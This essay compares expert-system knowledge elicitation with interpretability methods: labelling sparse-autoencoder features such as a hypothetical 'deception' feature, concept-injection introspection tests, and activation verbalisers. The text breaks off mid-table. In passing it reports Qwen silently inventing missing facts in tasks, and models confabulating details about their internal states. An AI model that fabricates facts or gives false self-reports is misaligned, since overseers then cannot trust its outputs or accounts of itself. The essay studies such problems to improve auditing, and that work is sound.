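# Checking the meanings people assign to a model's internal units, with methods from knowledge elicitation

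## Rules, hidden units and the names people give them

Training determines what each of a neural network's thousands or millions of internal values responds to, but it doesn't produce descriptions of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, add the descriptions afterwards. They may conclude that one value tracks legal language and another tracks deception, and people who audit models for dangerous behaviour then use those descriptions in their reasoning.

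Builders of expert systems faced a similar problem from the 1970s to the 1990s. These programs give advice by applying rules written to capture a specialist's knowledge. The builders drew out this knowledge through interviews, think-aloud sessions, sorting tasks and other methods, collectively called knowledge elicitation. They then had to check whether their rules matched what the specialist did.

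### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that a group at Stanford University began work on it in the early 1970s. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, combined programming ideas from colleagues with medical knowledge from two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The program's two main parts were a knowledge base, which held the rules, and an inference engine, which applied them to a patient. The knowledge base held 200 rules in 1975, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978.

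Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of these rules, RULE036. It concerns an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample, and it has three conditions:

- the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test);
- the organism is rod-shaped;
- the organism is anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen.

If all three hold, MYCIN concludes that there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. Each condition is a predicate, meaning that it has a name and is true or false of a case. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient also have certainty factors, and MYCIN gives the whole premise the lowest factor among its predicates. If a physician is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.7 sure that the organism is anaerobic,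 the premise gets a factor of 0.7, and MYCIN lowers the certainty of its conclusion accordingly.

A knowledge engineer turns a doctor's experience into lines like these by questioning the doctor and writing the rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes how the two work together. They first name the relevant concepts and spell out how those concepts relate. Then they begin a long cycle in which the expert proposes a rule, the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to check whether it broke anything, and the expert tries the system on new cases until something goes wrong. The builders expected misunderstandings because the engineer knows far less about the subject, and because the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too limited for solving hard problems.

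A rule's meaning could change even during a single entry. The 1974 version of MYCIN let an engineer type a rule in something close to English. In the chapter's example, the conditions include "the organism is a gram negative rod" and "you think the portal was the GI tract". The program translated the entry into its internal code, then back into English, and printed the result as RULE200 for approval. The printed version had separate predicates for the stain and the shape, which was an improvement, but it also turned "you think the portal was" into a plain statement about where the organism entered the body. The engineer approved the rule even though its wording no longer expressed that doubt, which the certainty factors could still record.

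### Hidden units, features and labels

A hidden unit is one number computed inside a neural network, between its input and its output. In a language model, which takes in text and predicts how it continues, researchers call many of the hidden units neurons, and a neuron activates on a piece of text when its value there is positive. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that interpreting a model by describing what each neuron responds to often fails because a single neuron tends to activate on a mixture of unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them.

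Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the hidden units that they treat as one item of meaning. The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard recipe. Take the list of numbers *x* that one layer of the model produces for a piece of text. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero:

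*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

The new list *f* is much longer than *x*, but typically fewer than 1% of its entries are above zero for any one input. A decoder then uses a second matrix to approximately reconstruct *x* from *f*. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises too many active entries. Each entry of *f* is called a feature. The procedure doesn't refer to meaning, so the features are numbered but not named.

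People name a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they share. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label as mathematics, and another that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which a reader would label as misspellings. A sparse autoencoder usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but researchers who inspect them by hand typically manage around a hundred. Language models therefore write most labels from the same sort of evidence, and also grade them, for instance by using the label to predict where the feature will activate. Researchers have no set of correct answers to check either step against.

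*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. A feature can evidently get a good label score even if training did not discover it in the model.

### What a rule describes and what a label describes

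A rule in an expert system describes a human expert's judgement, whereas a label on a feature describes the model. People write and judge the labels, but none of them has inside knowledge of the model.

| | Expert system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the words describe | A specialist's judgement | A model's internal computation |
| Who writes the words | A knowledge engineer, with the specialist | A person or a language model, from examples |
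| Who can correct them | The specialist, within limits | Anyone who runs a test on the model |
| What the words do | The program acts on the rule | The model runs the same with or without the label |

A person's approval of a label for a hidden unit is weaker evidence than an expert's approval of rules drawn from their own knowledge. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* describes teachback, in which the engineer explains the acquired knowledge to the expert, who then confirms or amends it. Shadbolt warns that experts cannot always put what they do into words and sometimes justify a sound decision with a spurious reason, so their confirmation is fallible, but it still comes from the person whose judgement the rules are meant to describe. Someone who reads twenty passages and agrees that "deception" is a good label for them is more like a second knowledge engineer who reads the first one's interview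 notes and finds the rules sensible.

The units also differ in origin. MYCIN has a predicate for fever because its builders wanted one, whereas a model's features arise from training and may not fit any word in any language. However, a researcher can run a model on any input as often as needed, record every hidden unit and change one to see what follows, which no knowledge engineer could do with a physician. The case for applying knowledge elicitation methods to models is an argument from analogy, and it is weakest where a method depends on the expert's ability to recognise a correct description.

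### McDermott's warning

Names can mislead the people who choose them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." His remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anybody still believed that it carried out some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

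The same test works on stored facts. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol HAPPINESS to a symbol STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, on the website Read the Sequences, repeats McDermott's suggestion of renaming the second symbol G1073, after which the link "looks much more dubious." The renaming removes an English meaning that the reader relied on but the program never used.

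MYCIN does fairly well on this test. It stores its symbol FEBRILE with a question to ask the physician ("Is the patient febrile?") and an English phrase to use when printing rules. A programmer could rename the symbol G1073 throughout the code without changing the advice, as long as the question stayed the same. The physician connects the symbol to fever by reading the question, considering the patient and typing an answer.

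A feature has no such question to connect it to the world. It starts out with only a number, such as 11,402, which is the kind of uninformative name McDermott recommended. The labeller then replaces the number with a word, and whoever relies on that word takes on the burden of proof that McDermott put on the programmer. Mitchell argues that even experts who use human terms as shorthand can let the terms shape how they think about a system. An auditor who has spent a week watching a unit called "deception" runs the same risk.

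### Four ways the label "deception" can be wrong

In an invented example, feature 11,402 is most active on passages in which one character lies to another, and a language model has labelled it "deception". Each of the errors below requires a different kind of evidence.

The label may misstate what activates the feature. Perhaps the passages about lying also contained many words like "secret" and "hidden", and the feature responds to those words anywhere, including in a recipe with a secret ingredient. The recipe is a close negative, a test case that resembles the label's cases but should not activate the feature if the label is right. In Feldhus and Kopf's terms, a label has purity if it includes only things the feature responds to, and coverage if it includes all of them. The recipe shows a failure of coverage because it activates the feature but falls outside the label. A lie in plain,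 polite language that doesn't activate the feature shows a failure of purity. Kim and colleagues describe a related problem called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature activates instead. An auditor who monitored only feature 11,402 would miss any lies among those exceptions.

A label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still mislead readers about how the feature affects the output. A feature that activates on lies might help the model write a swindler's dialogue, help it recognise a scam and warn the user, or have hardly any effect. To find out, an evaluator has to intervene, for example by artificially raising the feature's value and checking whether the text changes as one would expect from the label. Feldhus and Kopf consider tests of this type the most rigorous, and report that most automated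 metrics still measure only correlation. RULE036 is printed with both its premise and its conclusion, whereas a feature usually gets one phrase, written by someone who has seen only what activates it. Readers then take that phrase as a description of what the feature does.

Two people can also accept the same label and mean different things by it. One auditor might use "deception" only for statements intended to create a false belief. Another might include bluffing at poker, role play and tactful omissions, and some readers would count an honest mistake that left a user misinformed. They could all agree that the word fits the same passages and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Kim and colleagues note that the language models that write labels also differ, often producing contradictory explanations of the same feature. They use agreement among several models as a proxy for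 reliability, but acknowledge that the models may agree because they share a bias.

Finally, the label may hold only for the cases somebody examined, which were the strongest activations in one collection of text. Feature 11,402 might respond to something else in computer code, in another language, or at lower levels of activation. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the underlying dataset limits which concepts a description can contain, and they call for "stress tests" on adversarial and unfamiliar text.

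The way auditors find features can add to this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that a search through thousands of candidates will turn up many apparent correlations with any target by chance. If an auditor searches 16,384 features for ones that are more active on deceptive transcripts, and accepts any match that chance would produce once in a thousand tries, about 16 features would pass even if none were related to deception.

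### Verification and validation

Engineers who tested expert systems distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is right about the world or the expert. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, repeat a short version of this distinction, in which verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system".

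The MYCIN rules show the difference. EMYCIN, a tool that grew out of MYCIN, compared each new rule with the existing ones. It reported a contradiction when two rules had the same premises but conflicting conclusions, and subsumption when one rule's premises were a subset of another's and both reached the same conclusion. It would report subsumption for RULE036 and RULE200, because all three predicates of RULE036 appear among the five of RULE200 and both rules conclude *Bacteroides*. A program can detect this without any knowledge of microbiology, but it can't determine in the same way whether either rule is true of bacteria or matches how a specialist reasons. O'Keefe and O'Leary trace the difficulty to the fact that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, so the software can be free of errors while the model is wrong.

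By analogy, verification of a label would check the labelling process, including whether the passages came from the right feature and whether the grader compared its predictions with the right activations. Validation would check whether "deception" correctly describes feature 11,402. For a MYCIN rule, the gold standard (the answer accepted as correct) could be either the expert's judgement or the facts about the bacteria, because an expert can be mistaken and a rule can faithfully copy the mistake. For a label, the only standard is the model's behaviour, including its internal activity.

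O'Keefe and O'Leary call validation figures such as "90% correct" meaningless, because they depend on which cases the testers chose. Their example is a system that predicts bankruptcy. Roughly 95 to 98% of firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a system could classify 90 to 95% of all firms correctly and still catch no more than a quarter to a half of the bankruptcies. Deception is presumably rare in ordinary transcripts too, so a "deception" feature that was almost always inactive would look accurate on a random sample.

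### How often people check the labels

Feldhus and Kopf sort the ways of evaluating labels into five families: having a second model simulate the feature from its label, testing the label against inputs, testing it against outputs, comparing its wording with a known answer, and asking people. The survey finds that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research, although the labels are meant for human readers. Its table of methods lists seven studies that used human judges.

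The survey suggests two possible reasons. The first is that judging what a polysemantic unit "does" is difficult, costly and ambiguous. The second is that researchers have traditionally written explanations for experts who are debugging a model, and paid less attention to lay readers. The first problem seems hard to avoid at current scale, since checking a hundred features by hand covers about 0.6% of the smallest autoencoder in the usual range and 0.04% of the largest. The second reason applies less to a safety audit, whose conclusions may go to people unfamiliar with model internals.

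When researchers do ask people, they usually show them passages that strongly activate the feature and ask whether the label is a correct and plausible summary. The judges see the same kind of evidence that produced the label. They can catch a careless summary this way, but they have little chance to notice a close negative, an unexpected effect on the output or a collection of text where the label fails. MYCIN's developers, by comparison, had the program's performance measured against that of Stanford specialists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes how such errors can lead to more errors: people read too much into features, strong claims pass weak validation, and those claims influence the choice of the next dataset.

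## What experts say while they work, and what models say about themselves

Someone who judges a feature's label sees only examples of when the feature activates. Knowledge engineers had another source of evidence, because an expert could talk while solving a case. The transcript is called a verbal protocol, and turning it into rules is called protocol analysis. The method's value depends on how closely people's reports match their thinking, which psychologists disputed around 1980. Researchers now face a similar problem with language models, which readily answer questions about their own internal states.

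### From a transcript to a rule

In protocol analysis, the engineer first gives the expert a realistic case and asks them to say what they are thinking as they work, without explaining or justifying it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, treat the distinction between reporting thoughts and explaining them as essential, because explaining a step makes people think about things they would otherwise have ignored, and that can change how they do the task. Practice also helps. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave volunteers a full training session before the real tasks, and said "Please tell me what you are thinking" whenever someone fell silent for more than a few seconds. The researchers needed this prompt only about once in 50 trials.

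The engineer records everything the expert says, along with what they do, such as the tests they order and the diagnosis they reach. Someone then transcribes the recording and splits the transcript into segments of one thought each. The engineer codes the segments by assigning each one to one of a small set of categories. In this invented example, a physician thinks aloud about a new patient.

| Segment | Code |
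|---|---|
| "Headache, and the neck's stiff." | Notes findings |
| "Could be meningitis." | Proposes a diagnosis |
| "How long has this been going on?" | Asks for a finding |
| "Two weeks. That's slow." | Interprets a finding |
| "So I'm thinking TB more than the usual bacteria." | Revises the diagnosis |

The engineer infers rules from the order of the codes. These might include "if the patient has a headache and a stiff neck, consider meningitis" and "if the symptoms have lasted more than a week, favour a slow infection such as tuberculosis". The physician never mentioned a week, so the engineer had to pick a threshold below two weeks. The engineer can easily introduce errors at this step.

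The engineer tests the rules against the next transcript. The new case might be a patient whose headache and stiff neck began yesterday. The engineer writes down the rules' prediction that the physician will consider meningitis, ask about duration and favour a fast-developing infection. If the physician does all this but first asks about a recent head injury, the rules are missing a step. If the physician still suspects tuberculosis, the rule about duration is wrong or too simple. The engineer revises the rules and moves on to a third case.

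### Nisbett and Wilson's evidence against self-reports

This procedure assumes that the physician's words reflect the physician's reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that people explain a response by working out which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how it came about.

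In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the researchers suggested that position might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

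In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. The researchers expected that students who had learned "ocean–moon" would be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but the influence they reported didn't match the actual effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably affected.

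Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds the person typically thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Some had first seen a useless decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that the decoy had helped and the swinging cord had not.

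People who had only read a description of such experiments predicted much the same influences that participants reported, including the mistaken ones. If participants' reports are no more accurate than outsiders' guesses, we have no reason to credit participants with inside knowledge.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that people might report accurately if someone coached them to pay attention to a process and then interrupted them in the middle of it.

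### Ericsson and Simon's condition

Ericsson and Simon replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they attend to. In their model, whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, and they can report it directly. If the information was never there, a person asked about it has to infer an answer. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report "315", the product of 7 and 45, because they have to remember it for the next step. They can't report how they retrieved the product of 7 and 5, because only the result of that retrieval enters short-term memory.

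Ericsson and Simon therefore predict that what people say while doing a task will be accurate but incomplete, and that thinking aloud will at most slow them down a little. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, but they doubt any statement about why one thing led to another. They would trust the physician's "Could be meningitis" as a sign that the diagnosis had come to mind, but they would not trust an added "because of the neck" as an explanation of why it had.

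The two accounts differ more over reports made afterwards. Ericsson and Simon expect a fairly accurate report if the task was short and people are asked about it immediately, because some of the information is still in short-term memory. They expect accuracy to fall with delay, and with general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?", which invite people to theorise. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to theorise about causes even seconds later, and to be right only when the real cause happens to be obvious.

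Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies in the 1977 review mostly did not meet their condition. In some, researchers asked participants for information they never had, such as why they behaved differently from people in another group. In others, researchers asked too late, or asked questions that participants could answer from general knowledge. In support of reports made during a task, Ericsson and Simon cite a reanalysis of a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card. They placed the card where the rule implied on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, following a sorting rule just after stating it is much simpler than making a diagnosis.

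Their model also implies that the protocols knowledge engineers collect are most likely to leave out the parts of a job that a specialist has practised most. Practice makes mental steps automatic, so they no longer pass through short-term memory and the specialist can't report them.

### The 1989 test

Russo and colleagues tested these predictions on 24 students. Each student did four tasks, each under a different condition: working silently, thinking aloud, or reporting their thoughts just after each problem. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not affect accuracy on anagrams or gambles. It could affect accuracy on mental addition, which already fills short-term memory, and on Raven's matrices, where people have to translate pictures into words.

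| Task | Expected risk to accuracy | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Yes | 14 points lower | 7% longer (not significant) |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | No | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | No | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | Yes | No significant change | 7% longer (not significant) |

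Thinking aloud caused about 14 extra errors per 100 additions and prevented about 20 per 100 gambles. The researchers suspect that people took fewer shortcuts on the gambles because someone was listening. The theory was wrong about two of the four tasks, since it predicted that thinking aloud would affect performance on the matrices but not on the gambles.

Reports made afterwards left out a lot of detail. People who had only their own answer in front of them when they reported made 25% fewer statements about addition problems than people who were thinking aloud, and 74% fewer about matrices. For addition, they left out 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the final ones.

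Showing people the problem again created a different risk, because they could solve it afresh and report steps they hadn't taken the first time. On addition, they reported 5.2 early steps per problem, compared with 3.6 from people thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues took the difference as a sign of fabrication, but they could not calculate an exact rate without a true record of anyone's thoughts.

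They recommended that researchers include a silent control group rather than rely on theory to predict when thinking aloud is harmless. They still considered protocols worth collecting and wrote that no other method gave comparable insight into how people process information.

### What protocols revealed about MYCIN

Engineers can also use protocols to check existing rules. William Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. The rules looked suitable because MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations. However, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) report in *NEOMYCIN* that protocols from experts solving the same cases showed that MYCIN did not organise or use its knowledge as the experts did.

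MYCIN used the same data as a physician and some of the same intermediate concepts, but it searched exhaustively. It asked a question only when its current rule needed the answer, so its questions seemed to jump at random between diagnoses. Physicians let striking findings suggest a diagnosis, asked follow-up questions about it, and kept revising a list of possibilities. MYCIN's builders had never set out to simulate human reasoning, and the mismatch did not make its advice wrong. But it meant that evaluating the advice could not show whether the program reasoned like a specialist.

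Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, drawing on psychological studies of diagnosis as well. They separated several kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together, a problem Clancey had found by analysing the rules themselves:

- Trigger rules link a striking finding to a diagnosis worth considering. On learning of a stiff neck, the program can ask about headache and then consider meningitis.
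- The differential is the list of diagnoses under consideration, and it limits which rules the program tries.
- A taxonomy arranges diseases from general to specific, and includes non-infectious causes such as tumours, which MYCIN ignored.
- Meta-rules hold the strategy and don't mention any particular disease. One tells the program to find two diagnoses on the list that differ in some feature, and to ask a question that separates them.

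A printed trace from December 1980 shows NEOMYCIN working on the case of a four-year-old boy who had double vision. The program classified the double vision as a neurological sign, and a trigger rule added meningitis to its list of possible diagnoses with a certainty of 0.7. The program then asked how many days the boy had had abnormal signs. The answer, 13, counted as evidence for chronic meningitis (0.3) and against acute meningitis (−0.3). MYCIN's inference engine did not allow such follow-up questions.

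The trace shows NEOMYCIN following the intended strategy on one simple case, with only one or two rules for each hypothesis. To show that it reasoned like a physician, the builders would also have had to compare its questions with a physician's protocol on a case they had not used to design it.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Language models learn from text in which people often describe their thoughts, so they can produce a convincing self-report whether or not it is true. To check a self-report, researchers need to know the right answer, which they can ensure by changing the model's activations themselves.

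In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its activations, a method called concept injection. To get the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word, and named the right concept.

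Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use reported an injected thought. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models without training as assistants also made false reports fairly often, and none succeeded more often than it made false reports. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain its successes.

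The explanation in the prompt had a large effect. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. Ericsson and Simon warned that answers to a question that reveals what the researcher expects are weaker evidence than undirected reports, and the same caution applies to the answers the model gave after reading the explanation.

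Even a successful answer can contain invented details. After Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment confirms that the model identified the concept, but not that the two constellations appeared or that they were vivid. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected a "bread" pattern into the activations just before that word, the model said the word was intentional. That answer was false even though it depended on the model's internal state, rather like the reports of Maier's participants who credited the decoy.

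In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided having to judge free-form answers. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in the text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not draw clues from its own writing. The table averages results over six versions of the task, which used digits, letters or words as labels, either in order or shuffled.

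| Model | Correct position | False reports with no injection | Range of false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% | 3–27% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% | 3–87% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% | 0–50% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models had some information about the injection. However, these figures are favourable because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The rate of false reports also varied widely. LLaMA reported an injection when there was none 3% of the time with letters in order and 87% of the time with shuffled digits.

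The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One group affects whether the model reports a change. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads help select the position. When they redirected the router heads to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer, even though the injection had not moved. Critics have suggested that models in such experiments may only detect that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues reply that this can still count as introspection. The objection matters more for checking labels, because a model can locate a change without identifying what it means.

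*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested something closer to a report made after a task. A concept was injected into Qwen-32B, another open model, during the first part of a conversation and removed before the question. The text the model read was the same with or without the injection, but under some prompts its answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper's explanation is that a trace of the injection persists and later processing uses it. Ericsson and Simon explain accurate reports made shortly after a task in much the same way.

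### Training another model to describe activations

Researchers can train a second model to describe the activations of the model under study, instead of questioning that model directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language as input. Its training questions have known answers, such as which words came before or after a given point in the text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these oracles could also recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

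Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a description *z*. Another, the reconstructor, uses only *z* to produce an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training the two together minimises the reconstruction error:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain a lot of information about it. Statements in the description can still be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the method's developers found verifiably false claims about the input text, at a rate that did not fall with training. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the source text is about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, but the description mentions UC Berkeley and a Korean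 club at Loyola Chicago.

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers with a language model that was given only the input text. The text-only model did as well or better on one common group of tests. As with Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants and outside observers, there is no need to assume that the verbalisers used information from inside the model on those tests.

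Bazzani and Mossing designed harder tests for the open model Qwen3-8B. In one, Qwen had to judge a writer's age group or native language, or when a book was written. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so at least one outside reader could find the information there.

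Another test used impossible office tasks in which Qwen reliably made up a missing fact and didn't disclose it. A second language model checked the descriptions for signs that Qwen had represented the fact as invented. It wrongly found such signs in about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without fabrication. How often it detected real cases varied so much between training runs that the researchers would not use this test to compare versions of their method.

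They also tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accurate ones. This helped when they did it briefly at the end of training, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The Korean event became an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". A labeller who wants a high accuracy score can also be less specific, by replacing "deception" with "something about communication".

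### Does Ericsson and Simon's condition apply to a model?

The condition requires a distinction between the information a person is attending to and everything else. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a possible counterpart. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. It measures how a small change in the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would alter the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

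*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from effects that occur in only one context. The researchers multiply an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and convert the result into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few of these word-linked patterns are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

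This resembles the small part of human thought that, in Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report, unlike the automatic processing around it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace, their term for information that many parts of the brain can use at once. But the lens selects patterns because they lead to words, so it is unsurprising that a model can report them. Being ready to say a word also may not be the same as attending to something.

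Ericsson and Simon say that people can't remember how they would have acted in different circumstances, because that information was never in memory. This prediction carries over well to models. Bazzani and Mossing tested a similar case by showing Qwen 30 questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error, and checked whether the descriptions could reveal this. Performance improved early in training, but neither further training nor a better design raised it after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They also cite an earlier study in which several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of changing a prompt.

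Thinking aloud has less of a parallel in models. A model's words become part of its input, so its report on its own state can draw on what it has just written. In one of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 first reported detecting nothing, then wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it didn't belong, and then changed its answer. A report can therefore be correct without direct access to the activations, and asking for one can alter the computation that follows. Researchers can measure that effect by running the same task with and without the request for a report, which is the silent control that Russo and colleagues recommended.

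One could test the condition directly by injecting many concepts, using the lens to find which ones entered the reportable set, and comparing the accuracy of the model's reports for concepts inside and outside that set. Neither Lindsey nor Zou and colleagues sorted their trials this way.

Lindsey's trials with random patterns cast doubt on checking a label by injecting the feature and asking the model what it notices. When he injected them at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it offered, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. If the model answered "deception" after an auditor injected feature 11,402, the auditor would have to test that answer like any other proposed label.

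## Sorting tasks and independent naming

Knowledge engineers knew that experts often couldn't explain their own decisions, so they also used tasks that didn't call for explanations. Shadbolt calls these tasks "contrived" because, unlike discussing or solving a case, they aren't part of an expert's normal work. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) describes them as tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without the researcher necessarily asking about it. In a sorting task, the expert decides which things belong together and names the groups. If several people do the task separately, a researcher can compare their groups and names.

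### Card sorts

In a card sort, the engineer writes each concept on a card, shuffles the cards and asks the expert to sort them into piles and name each pile. The expert then sorts the cards again on a different basis, and repeats this for as many rounds as the engineer wants.

In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times: by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine content, quartz content, silica content and density. The seven piles a rock was placed in together describe it. Andesite, for instance, was fine-grained, medium in colour, formed at the surface, free of olivine, possibly containing quartz, below 68% silica and of medium density. The engineer can turn this description into a rule with seven conditions. Some of them will be redundant, since a fine-grained rock will have formed at the surface anyway.

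The results also show which distinctions are missing. The expert put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite in the same pile in all seven sorts, so a program with only these rules could not tell them apart. How often two rocks share a pile is a rough measure of how similar the expert considers them. Granite shared a pile with microgranite in six of the seven sorts, with gabbro in two and with basalt in none.

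The format of a sorting task seems to matter little. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues (1992) compared sorting labels on a computer screen, cards and actual items, and found no significant differences in the types of knowledge obtained.

### Laddered grids

A laddered grid is a concept diagram that the expert and the engineer draw together. *Laddering*, by Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, describes the method as structured questioning that establishes a hierarchy. The engineer moves down the hierarchy by asking for examples of a concept, and up by asking what several concepts have in common. To separate two neighbouring concepts, the engineer asks for the key difference between them. In Shadbolt's transcript, a geologist calls dacite medium-grained, lists other medium-grained rocks, and separates two of them, dolerite and granodiorite,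 by their quartz.

Nine rocks have a grain size in both of Shadbolt's examples, so we can compare them.

| Rock | Card sort | Laddered grid |
|---|---|---|
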